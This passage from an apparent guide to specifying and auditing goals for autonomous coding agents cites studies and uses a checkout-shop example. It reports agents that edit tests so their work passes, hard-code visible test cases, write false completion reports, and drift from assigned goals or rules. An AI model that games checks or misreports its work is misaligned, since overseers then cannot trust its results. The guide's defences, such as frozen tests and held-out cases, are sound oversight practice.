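Their main experiment shows the value of an outside check. They built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent received each request in a new conversation and built on its earlier work. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results. On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. A request that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often.

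Telling the agent once that verification had failed and letting it attempt one repair raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. For the two models tested on this, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of saying only that the work had failed. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two percentage points. But repairs sometimes caused passing tests to fail, and the share of chains where this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

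The numbers may differ for a goal run because it is one long task in one thread. The result is still a reason to check the work at intermediate points, before the agent builds on a mistake, and to rerun the old tests after every repair.

### Tests that agents write for their own work

OpenAI's "Implement PLAN.md" sample goal also includes "creating tests for each milestone", so the agent writes both the code and much of the evidence that it works.

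Agents can write good tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests written by Claude, Cursor and Codex with tests written by people. It used the mutation score, which is the share of small deliberate faults that a set of tests detects. Claude's tests scored 75%, Cursor's 65%, Codex's 55% and the human tests 57%. The agents' tests also ran more of the code than the human tests did.

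But a mutation score measures how well tests detect changes to the existing code. Suppose the shop's agent writes a checkout that confirms orders before they pass the fraud check, and a test that expects this. The test will fail if anyone changes that behaviour, even to correct it.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found this kind of shared error in programs that calculate how materials deform under load. The model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation to work out its tests' expected results, so the tests passed even though the program failed four of the five benchmark checks. In 12% of the study's failed submissions, the agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test or its reading of the result. In another 6%, the agent changed the program after testing and submitted it without checking it again.

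*FeatureArc* (2026) measured how well agents' self-written tests predict whether their work passes hidden tests. Its agents added features to software in stages, and only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests. After a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. Among attempts at the same stage, 52.9% passed the hidden tests after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one, so the self-test's result predicted little. Agents usually dismissed a failing self-test, and they first checked whether the test had already failed before their change in only 23 of 321 cases.

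Agents may also test the wrong layer of the software. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents are especially likely to add mocks, which can make tests easier to generate but worse at checking real interactions.

A self-written check can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had agents write programs to judge other agents' solutions. Some of these programs imposed conditions that the task didn't justify, such as which files a solution could change. In eight of the 16 it examined, the agent had tried its program only on solutions that met the unjustified condition, so it never discovered the problem. For the shop, a script that requires a unique key on every payment request would reject a checkout that prevents double charges another way.

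*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends breaking the code on purpose when a single agent writes both the code and its tests. The owner, or a separate agent, could remove the fraud check from a copy of the checkout code and run the tests. If they all still pass, none of them tests for the fraud rule. Some deliberate changes don't affect the software's behaviour, so a test that still passes isn't always bad. To find out whether a test is too strict, the owner can run it on a different design that is also correct.

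### When visible tests become the target

Tests that someone else wrote are less likely to share the agent's misunderstandings, but they have a different weakness once the agent can run them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, a set of components that other programs could use. Because a library does nothing until a program uses it, the 222 tests of how the table should behave ran on a small demonstration program.

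In six runs, the agents couldn't run these tests. They delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the tests. The agents wrote their own tests, but those didn't cover the table's interactive behaviour. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the 222 tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the 12, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration program, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. One run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent's final report listed sorting, selection and resizing as finished parts.

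The tests were legitimate, and a proper library would have passed all of them, but they didn't check whether the library was doing the work. The study covered only two agents and 18 runs, too few to show how common this is, but it happened even when the agents were told to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap in 30 larger programming tasks. The visible tests covered features one at a time, while the held-out tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test would do both in one query. The specification required the combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

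Every leading agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but gaps remained on the held-out ones. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs. The shop's checkout could pass separate tests of speed and fraud clearance but still fail when a slow fraud check and a late payment reply happen together.

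### AgentSWE: visible examples and held-out acceptance

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) is the benchmark closest to commissioning work from an agent. It gives coding agents 25 commissions to build or improve other agents. Ten are for a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, ten are for new capabilities in an existing product, and five are for a higher score on a measurable objective.

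For each creation and editing task, the coding agent received the full written requirement and two visible development cases. It could submit its work repeatedly and get scores and feedback on those cases. When development ended, the researchers froze the result and ran it on six held-out cases, some of which tested parts of the requirement that the visible cases didn't cover. A model graded each run out of 100, using criteria taken from the requirement.

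In the main comparison, the strongest coding agents averaged 19.1 on creation and 31.6 on editing. Eleven creation runs finished development with a score of at least 90, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of the eleven had hard-coded the two visible cases.

Reading the code would not have revealed much of this. A model scored the source code from every creation run without executing it. Excluding the weakest coding agent's work, these scores averaged 44.2 for deliveries that scored zero on the held-out cases and 45.8 for the others. The coding agents' own reports weren't reliable either. In nine of 61 final reports on creation and optimization tasks, the agents claimed something that the run's records contradicted, and in all nine they claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure, so an owner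 can give more weight to an agent's admission that something is missing than to its claim of success.

In a smaller experiment on two creation tasks, providing two visible cases instead of none raised the average score by 34.3 points on one task and 29.3 on the other. Providing four improved neither score further and lowered one. Asking the coding agent to write extra cases and test its work from start to finish raised one average from 39.2 to 48.9, but this was within the normal variation between runs, and the other average barely changed.

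The visible cases came from the benchmark, not from the coding agent, so AgentSWE doesn't measure what happens when an agent chooses its own evidence. The gap might then be larger, because the agent would pick cases it had already thought of, or smaller, if the agent covered more of the requirement than two examples can. The main comparison also used models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the scores will become outdated sooner than the reason for holding some cases back.

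### What to fix before the run and keep out of reach

Cuadron and Gupta found that telling an agent about failures improves its work, while Ma and colleagues found that giving it the tests can distort the work. The agent in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment got much less feedback, with one message after a failed request, while the agent in the other experiment could rerun 222 named tests until they passed. An owner can get some of the benefits of both feedback and withheld tests by letting the agent run one set of checks while it works and reserving another for acceptance.

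The agent shouldn't be able to change either set. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, sorts a project's files into three levels of authority, which the shop could use like this:

| Level | What the agent may do | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Change the files | Most of the checkout code, and new tests |
| Propose | Suggest a change for the owner to decide | The payment and fraud code |
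| Frozen | Nothing | The existing tests, the benchmark, the simulated services and the pass marks |

In Kenny's system, the agent may add a check for a failure it has found, but it must not weaken an existing check or lower a threshold. It also must not change a feature and the way the system measures that feature in the same round, because it would then be grading its own repair. If the test environment is broken, the system records no score, since a missing database can look like a fault in the code. Kenny reports these rules as working practice and gives no figures on how much they help.

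Freezing a file stops the agent from editing it, but the agent can still tailor its code to the cases in it. The acceptance cases therefore need to be stored where the agent can't read them. Wang and colleagues kept the held-out cases, the scoring rules and the evaluator's credentials out of the coding agent's workspace. Cuadron and Gupta ran their grader in a separate container, an isolated environment that received only the code the agent had committed.

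For the shop, the visible check could be a script that simulates 1,000 orders at the rates found in the logs, with 200 slow fraud checks and 10 late payment replies. It would fail if more than 50 acknowledgements took 300 milliseconds or longer, if the shop confirmed any order before clearance, or if it charged any order twice. The faulty retry would charge 10 customers twice and fail at once. The agent can draft this script, but the owner should compare it with the interview record before freezing it. The goal text then needs a clause like this:

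```text
The work is done when ./accept.sh exits with status 0 on a fresh copy of
the final code. Show the command and its full output. Do not change
accept.sh, the existing tests or the simulated services. If one of them
seems wrong, stop and explain why.
```

Showing the script's full output gives Claude Code's small model evidence to evaluate. In Codex, it gives the owner a record to compare with the agent's claim. A Stop hook could run the script directly, as long as the agent can't edit the settings file that contains the hook.

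The held-back cases could combine conditions that the script tests separately, such as a late payment reply on an order whose fraud check later fails. The owner runs them after the agent has stopped. If one fails, the owner can tell the agent which one, but then needs a new case for the next acceptance test because the agent has seen the old one.

The owner still has to measure abandonment after release. With 10,000 checkouts a day, chance typically moves a daily rate of 8% by about 0.3 percentage points, so one day's figures could be enough to tell 8% from 9%. A full week would be safer, since customers may behave differently at weekends.

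## Auditing the goal before the run starts

The owner now has most of the pieces of a better goal: a rule about double charges, an acknowledgement that resolves the conflict with the fraud check, and a script that tests both. The agent still has to combine them into one text and can make new mistakes while doing so. The audit is a last check of that text before it becomes the goal.

Codex can draft a goal, set it and start work in one step, so a user who wants to audit the goal has to ask for a draft first and tell the agent to wait. In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue for reviewing specifications and acceptance criteria before work starts, because an agent can copy one bad requirement into the code, tests and documentation. They give no measurements, but the earlier sections of the checkout example show how a bad requirement spreads this way.

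### The eight steps

The first four steps use simple versions of tracing, refinement, obstacle analysis and conflict detection. "Engineer" here means anyone who can read the code.

| Step | What the reviewer looks at | What failure looks like | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace | The interview record beside the draft | A statement with no clause, or a clause with no statement | A second model makes the list, and the user checks it |
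| 2. Ask why | Each clause beside the purpose | Nobody knows what a clause is for, or every clause could hold while the purpose fails | The user, with the engineer's help on technical clauses |
| 3. List obstacles | Everything that must stay true or never happen | A believable event breaks a rule although the agent obeyed the text | The engineer and a second model |
| 4. Test for conflicts | The clauses in pairs, with any measurements | No program could satisfy both clauses in some situation | A second model searches, the engineer confirms, and the user chooses |
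| 5. Check the completion evidence | The completion check and its result on the unchanged code | The check passes before work starts, or passes software that breaks a rule | The engineer |
| 6. Check scope, permissions and stopping rules | The files, credentials and limits the agent will have | The agent can do damage, can't do what the goal requires, or has no limit | The engineer, with the user's approval |
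| 7. Decide concrete cases | Short situations, each with a question about the outcome | The draft leads to an outcome the user rejects, or to none | The user |
| 8. Approve, amend or reject | The list of failures | An open question could still change the result | The user |

The user approves the draft if the list of failures is empty. If better wording would fix every failure, the user amends the draft, then repeats the trace and the conflict test on the changed clauses. If the purpose is wrong, or the interview never covered something important, the user rejects the draft and the agent goes back to asking questions.

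### Auditing the checkout goal

Suppose the agent combines the earlier repairs into this draft:

```text
Reduce the 95th-percentile response time of the checkout from 900 ms to
under 300 ms. When a customer places an order, show "We have received
your order" in under 300 ms for at least 95% of orders. Confirm an order
only after its fraud check clears. If the check fails, cancel the order
and tell the customer. Charge each order at most once, even if the
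provider charges the card and then replies late or never. Add tests in
which the mock payment service does this. Keep the current payment
provider. Keep baskets in memory instead of in the database. All existing
tests must pass. The work is done when ./accept.sh exits with status 0.
Do not change accept.sh, the existing tests or the simulated services.
```

It looks thorough, and it is much better than the original three sentences. It also has at least ten problems.

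Five of the owner's six interview statements trace to a clause in the goal, but the abandonment target is still missing. The goal also includes a clause about keeping baskets in memory, which the owner never mentioned.

The owner asks the agent why the goal includes a clause about reading baskets from memory. The agent explains that this saves time on every page. The owner deletes the clause because it describes a technique rather than something they want, and because restarting the server would empty every customer's basket.

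The opening sentence is also out of date, because the agent wrote it before the owner agreed that the fast response would be the acknowledgement. "Response" there could still mean the confirmation, which can't be fast for the 20% of orders with a slow fraud check, so the owner deletes that sentence too.

The 8% abandonment target should go back in, but the agent can't reach it by itself and might use up its budget trying. The owner therefore adds it as background, not as a condition for finishing.

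To **list obstacles**, the engineer asks what besides a confirmation commits the shop to an order, and finds that the warehouse packs unconfirmed orders. The acknowledgement creates a new obstacle, because the server could crash after showing "We have received your order" but before saving the order. The customer would then wait for a parcel that nobody will send.

The audit should check whether any of the goal's requirements conflict. For example, the agent must add tests in which the mock payment service replies late, but the mock always answers in 50 milliseconds and the agent may not change it. Another conflict would arise if an existing test expected the first page after payment to read "Order confirmed". A checkout that acknowledges orders before confirming them would fail that test, which the agent also may not change.

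Both conflicts come from repairs that made sense separately. To resolve them before the run, the engineer gives the mock a setting for late replies, which `accept.sh` needs anyway, and rewrites the outdated test with the owner's agreement.

The engineer checks the completion evidence by running `accept.sh` on the unchanged checkout. It fails because the responses are too slow, as it should. But the script stops its timer when any page appears, so a "Please wait" page would pass. The engineer changes the script to stop the timer only when the text of the acknowledgement appears, and adds checks for the packing list and for refunds.

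**Checking scope, permissions and stopping rules.** The owner's policy lets the agent propose changes to payment and fraud code but not make them, yet the goal requires it to edit both. An unattended agent would have to stop at its first such edit or break the policy. The owner decides to let the agent edit those files on a separate branch, in commits (saved sets of changes) that contain nothing else, and will review them before release. The engineer also removes the live payment credentials from the agent's environment, so enforcing the rule against charging real cards doesn't depend on the agent obeying it. The draft doesn't limit the length of the run, so the owner sets a limit of 40 turns.

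**Decide concrete cases.** The second model proposes four situations for the owner to decide.

| Situation | Result under the draft | The owner's decision |
|---|---|---|
| A customer presses Pay twice and the checkout creates two orders | Two charges, one for each order | One order and one charge |
| The provider charges the card, then the fraud check fails | The shop cancels the order and may keep the money | A full refund |
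| The fraud check is slow on a $15 order | The order waits | The order waits |
| The fraud check has given no answer after an hour | Unclear | Undecided, so ask the fraud team |

The first case exposes a serious mistake. The owner said in the interview that the shop must charge *nobody* twice, but at some point this became "charge each *order* at most once", which allows two charges if a customer's second press creates a second order. The trace did not reveal the mistake because the two sentences look so similar.

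The last case shows why "undecided" must be an acceptable answer. The owner doesn't want to guess for the fraud team, so the order stays unconfirmed for now, and the owner settles the time limit before release.

### The corrected goal text

The owner amends the draft:

```text
Purpose (background, not a condition for finishing): help cut checkout
abandonment from 12% to 8%. The owner is lowering the delivery charge
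separately and will measure abandonment after release.
```

Build:
- When a customer places an order, save it, then show "We have received
  your order". Do this in under 300 ms for at least 95% of orders.
- Confirm every order, whatever its value, once its fraud check clears
  and not before. Keep unconfirmed orders off the packing list.
- If the check fails, cancel the order, refund any charge and tell the
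  customer. If the check gives no answer, leave the order unconfirmed.
- Charge the customer once per purchase, even if they press Pay twice
  or the payment provider replies late or never.
- Keep the current payment provider.

Limits:
- Work only on the branch "faster-checkout". Put changes to payment or
  fraud code in separate commits for the owner to review.
- Do not change accept.sh, the existing tests or the simulated services.
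- Do not release code to customers or charge real cards.

Done when ./accept.sh and all existing tests pass on a fresh copy of the
final code. Show each command and its full output.

Stop and explain if two of these rules conflict, if a check seems wrong,
or after 40 turns.
```

This has about 1,300 characters, a third of the limit. Its layout resembles what experienced developers already write. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers supervising coding agents and analysed 102 discussions on Reddit. Developers there described listing non-goals and writing a "change contract" that states which files an agent may edit and what it must not touch. One recommended writing a single line before the start: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes."

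### How well people review specifications and plans

The invented owner and engineer found every problem the example contained. Real reviewers do worse, at least in the nearest experiments.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 sets of rules, each person judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game. They could answer yes, no because some permitted plans lose, or no because no plan can obey the rules. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

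Participants erred towards approval. They were right more than half the time when the rules were good, but less than half the time when the rules permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone reading a goal text can easily do the same by imagining only a run that goes well. The audit requires them to imagine a run that obeys every word of the goal and still goes badly.

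People who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the formulas into English didn't measurably improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The task was unfamiliar and artificial, and an owner reading about their own shop has an advantage that these participants lacked. Still, the result suggests that writing a goal in plain English doesn't guarantee that it is easy to check.

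People also trust faulty plans written by AI. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making card payments and booking flights. The assistant drafted a plan for each task, and three of the six had flaws. The researchers scored how well people's trust matched each plan's quality. The scores averaged between 0.75 and 0.97 for the sound plans, but only between 0.03 and 0.27 for the flawed ones, because many people thought the flawed plans were trustworthy.

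About half of the participants could edit the plans. The worst plan combined two actions in one step, which made the assistant skip a transaction. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right outcome, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But editing also lowered the quality of the three perfect plans, from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, which is a reason to amend a goal only where the audit has found a specific failure. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model by now, so the effects may be larger or smaller with newer models.

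Interviews with developers suggest why flawed plans get through review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from one company. Many judged an agent's work by the apparent quality of its plan, and some skimmed the agent's explanations for anything odd. They also deferred to agents on subjects they didn't know. One developer, describing a review of code that used an unfamiliar library, said, "I never used it, so yes you are right!"

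That is a problem for self-written goals, because users are most likely to ask an agent to draft a goal when they don't know the subject well. It is also why an engineer does the technical steps of the audit.

None of these studies tested an audit of a goal that a coding agent wrote for itself. Research on requirements for agents is also scarce. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that requirements received the least attention of any development stage. So the eight steps are a reasonable way to apply older methods, but nobody knows what share of errors they catch.

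### Why only the user can say whether the goal is right

Lahiri (2026) explains in *Intent Formalization* why a model can't do the whole audit, even though people readily approve bad specifications. Intent formalization is his term for translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check, which range from a few example tests to complete logical descriptions.

A user who asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A program that does either is correct for some users, and studying the request more closely won't reveal which result this user wants.

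Programmers can test code against a specification, but they have no similar reference for checking the specification itself. A model can find contradictions, gaps and odd consequences in it and predict what most users would want, but only the user who made the request can confirm what they meant.

A computer can still do much of the work once the user has supplied some examples. Lahiri uses two tests. A specification is *sound* if it accepts the correct result in every example. It is *complete* if it rejects the example when someone replaces the correct result with a wrong one. (This is a different property from the completeness of a goal refinement.)

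In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated completeness test found that it accepted an empty result even when the lists had elements in common, because it didn't require the program to include any elements.

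The draft's fraud clause had the same gap, because a shop that never confirms any order satisfies it. The corrected text requires the shop to confirm each order when its check clears, and not before.

### Using examples to expose a misreading

Since the user has to judge, the question is what to show them. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that shows people examples instead of asking them to approve a description. It works like this:

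1. A model writes several candidate programs for the same request, along with some tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user decides whether the program they want should pass that test.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the user, and repeats the process if necessary.

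To choose the test, TiCoder divides the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. If ten programs split five and five, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. If they split nine and one, the score is 0.11, and the user's answer will probably eliminate only one.

In a study with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities, each person had to find the correct program among several suggestions or report that there was none. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. Their ratings of their mental workload fell from 45 to 28 out of 100, and the task took no longer. In another version, where they had to supply the correct result of each test themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, but with so few participants, the difference from 40% could be due to chance.

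The second version did worse partly because people made mistakes in their answers. One test asked for the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the correct answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that people must be able to skip a test they aren't sure about.

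They also point out that people might not have noticed if the system had proposed 3. Showing an answer saves effort but can mislead people. In a goal audit, it seems sensible to show the answer when the question is a calculation and withhold it, as in the interview, when the question is about what the user wants.

To apply this to a goal text, the owner asks a model for two readings of a clause and a situation in which they lead to different results. For "Charge each order at most once", that situation is a customer pressing twice and creating two orders. At the end of their study, Siu and colleagues similarly suggest letting people choose between specifications instead of approving one, and showing example runs beside the rules.

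The TiCoder study used short Python functions, for which a computer can generate and run dozens of candidates, but that isn't practical for a checkout. A model can describe how two versions would differ, though it may miss some interpretations. Even so, deciding what should happen in four or five concrete cases takes a few minutes and has the best experimental support of any step in the audit.

### What a second model can contribute

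A second model is inexpensive to run and doesn't get tired, but its judgement is uneven. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), models checked specifications written by other models for errors. Across 405 questions, they agreed with the majority of three human judges 64% of the time, and they reported too many errors. The study recommends using models to flag suspicious specifications for a person to examine, not to make the final decision. The audit follows that advice. A false alarm takes a minute of the owner's time, while a missed error can spoil the run.

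The second model also needs an outside reference to compare the draft with, which for a goal text is the interview record. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that AI code review is circular without such a reference, because the reviewing model tends to share the writing model's mistakes. The owner can give the second model the record first, ask it to list the requirements, and only then show it the draft.

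The existing code is a poor substitute for that record. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement together with code that violated it. Some of the specifications they produced accepted the faulty code, usually because the model had followed the code instead of the requirement, not because its specification was too weak. A coding agent reads the project before it drafts a goal, so it could make the same mistake. If the shop's checkout already sends some confirmations early, the agent might treat that as normal and write the exception into the goal.

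Some developers in the discussions that Park and colleagues studied got more out of these reviews by using models from different companies. One developer found that a single review of everything produced generic advice, so they ran separate reviews for security, gaps in the tests and needless complexity. The audit can be split in the same way, with the owner asking for obstacles in one request and conflicts in another.

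Others let two models criticize a plan in turn until they agreed. This can improve a plan, but the agreement is weak evidence that the plan is what the user wants. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues ran the same prompt on two agents and felt more confident when the results were similar. If both agents have read the same incomplete draft, they can agree and both be wrong.

### How much there is to read

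Reading a goal is far quicker than reading the code the run produces. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a practitioner whose weekly code changes grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived, which is too much for anyone to review line by line.

But a short goal such as "Implement PLAN.md" can point to a long plan. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026), Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues asked several coding agents to specify and build the same tool for converting Oracle database scripts to PostgreSQL. Amazon's Kiro wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines, while Google's Gemini wrote one of about 193.

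Kiro's longer specification didn't lead to a better tool. After tuning, 57.8% of the scripts from Kiro's tool were valid and 14.8% ran without changes, compared with 60.2% and 28.8% for Gemini's. These differences reflect the agents as well as their specifications. The researchers also had agents swap specifications, which is a fairer comparison. The table gives the share of valid scripts before tuning.

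| Agent that built the tool | From Kiro's long specification | From Gemini's short specification |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 33.7% | 43.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemini | 0% (2.3% when repeated) | 45.5% |

All three did better on this measure with the short specification. But the two specifications also differed in content and organization, and most combinations had only one run, so this doesn't prove that shorter is better. When Copilot worked from a shortened version of Kiro's specification, 43.9% of its scripts were valid, almost the same as before. Length seems to be a poor guide to a specification's quality, so a long plan shouldn't reassure the owner.

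Length does affect the audit. If a careful reader gets through ten lines a minute, Gemini's specification takes about 19 minutes to read and Kiro's two hours and 40 minutes. Few owners would still be looking for missing rules in the third hour.

The owner can ask the agent to reorganize the plan so that everything that affects customers, money, data or permissions is on the first page, with the technical details after it. This is safer than auditing a summary, because the agent will follow the full plan, including anything the summary left out. The owner reads the first page closely, and the engineer or a second model checks the rest for decisions that belong on the first page. The owner should then freeze the plan file along with the tests, because somebody would have to read any changes the agent made after the audit.

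### When an audit pays

An audit saves money when it prevents a bad run. On average, it saves the chance that the goal is wrong, times the chance that the audit catches the error, times the loss that a wrong goal would cause:

```text
average saving = P(goal is wrong) × P(audit catches it) × loss
```

Suppose a goal has a 30% chance of being wrong, the audit catches 60% of wrong goals, and a wrong goal costs $2,000 in wasted work and repairs. The audit then saves an average of 0.3 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $360. If it costs $50 of people's time, the owner comes out $310 ahead on average. These figures are illustrative, so it's worth trying others.

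| Goal is wrong | Audit catches it | Loss | Average saving | After the $50 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | $2,000 | $360 | $310 |
| 30% | 20% | $2,000 | $120 | $70 |
| 5% | 60% | $2,000 | $60 | $10 |
| 30% | 60% | $200 | $36 | −$14 |
| 10% | 20% | $1,000 | $20 | −$30 |

The detection rate is the most doubtful of the three. 60% may be too optimistic for someone who just reads the draft and looks for mistakes, given how people did in the experiments. Even at 20%, the audit pays for itself when errors are common and expensive. With 60% detection and a $2,000 loss, the audit breaks even if about one goal in 24 is wrong.

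The calculation leaves out the harm an audit can do. Suppose the reviewer spoils 5% of the goals that were already right, as some participants did when they edited good plans. In the first row of the table, that costs 0.7 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $70 on average, and the audit is still worth $240. But when an agent's goals are nearly always right, unnecessary edits can do more harm than the audit prevents. In the third row, where only 5% of goals are wrong, they cost $95 and turn a gain of $10 into a loss of $85.

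A long plan also reduces the audit's net gain. If the reader's time costs $50 an hour, reading 1,597 lines at ten lines a minute costs about $133. The audit still gains a net $227 if the reader catches 60% of wrong goals, but it loses $13 if the reader tires and catches only 20%.

The loss varies most from job to job. If the checkout made 100 double charges a day and each took $20 of staff time to fix, they would cost $2,000 a day and might continue for weeks before anyone noticed. That justifies all eight steps, and probably a second engineer. If the agent is only tidying an internal report that the owner can restore with one command, it is enough to trace the owner's statements and look at the completion check.

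## Keeping the goal true to the user's intent during the run

The owner approved the checkout goal before the agent changed any code. After that, the agent can still depart from the written goal or discover that it rests on a false assumption, and the owner can want something else after seeing the first results. Each of these needs a different response.

| What has happened | Signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
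| The agent has departed from the goal text | Changes outside the agreed files, a test that used to pass and now fails, or work that serves no clause | Undo the change, repeat the rule and keep the goal as it is |
| A discovery has contradicted an assumption | A measurement or document disagrees with it, or several approaches fail for the same reason | Pause the work that depends on it and let the user decide what to change |
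| The user has changed their mind | The work meets every clause, but the user is unhappy with it | Edit the goal text and the completion check, then continue |

Suppose the shop's agent finds that saving an order takes more than 300 milliseconds for 10% of orders, because the database reserves the stock at the same time. The checkout can't save each order first and still acknowledge 95% of them within 300 milliseconds, so telling the agent to follow the goal more closely won't help. The agent could reserve the stock after the acknowledgement, but then two customers could order the last item, so the owner has to decide.

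Or suppose the owner tries the new checkout and decides that orders under $20 should get a confirmation immediately after all. The agent did what the goal required, so the owner has no bug to report.

It can be hard to tell drift from sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no agreed criterion for goal drift, and that agents on long tasks are supposed to adapt their subgoals. When the goal is written down, in most cases the agent has drifted if a clause of the goal no longer holds and the user didn't approve the change. Changing the method while every clause still holds is adaptation.

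### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They gave each model one goal, such as maximizing profits, then sent it news and emails favouring a competing goal, such as cutting emissions. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the model invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

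The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a plainly worded profit goal, their scores ended between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell significantly in every model when they were also told that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions.

In a harder version, the models first pursued a temporary goal and then had to return to the main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested against its main goal in 240 runs. Models were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. After the owner edits a goal, a coding agent could make a similar mistake by writing the new code correctly but leaving the old behaviour in place.

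Arike and colleagues suspect that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. Filling the conversation with a meaningless repeated token caused little drift, but replacing the model's past actions with random sentences caused more. They consider this evidence only suggestive. They advise against using the test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for the best model tested.

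Later results support that advice. Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran a similar simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps under pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Some recognized the correct goal and still failed to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading tests. In a second simulation, where the models set the order of patients in an emergency room, most of them recovered, so the effect depends on the setting.

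This matters to anyone who starts a run with a cheap model and switches to a better one in the same thread when the first gets stuck. It may be safer to start the better model in a new session with the goal text and the last version of the code that passed its tests.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave each coding agent 12 programming tasks in a row and a written rule to follow, while comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. In one test, the rule required the agent to save time by reusing an earlier login check, and the comments contained arguments for checking again. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first but was breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke that rule.

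The agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy, which their training presumably favours, and rarely away from them. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception and sometimes exposed private data. For the shop, this suggests that an agent is more likely to slow the checkout with an unrequested security check than to drop the fraud check. But the codebases were small, the researchers wrote the comments to be persuasive, and all three models are now old.

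The newest evidence is more reassuring about whether agents keep to the main objective. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents spent hours building browser games, making around a thousand model calls per build. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all of its work still served the task. Most of the unplanned work came from additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. Kimi K3 scored 96.1% for keeping to the task, or 99.3% excluding violations of process rules.

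So the large drift that Arike and colleagues found doesn't seem to occur in current models under ordinary conditions. An owner has more reason to worry that an agent will break a rule during a long run than that it will drift from its goal.

### Rules that disappear when the agent summarizes

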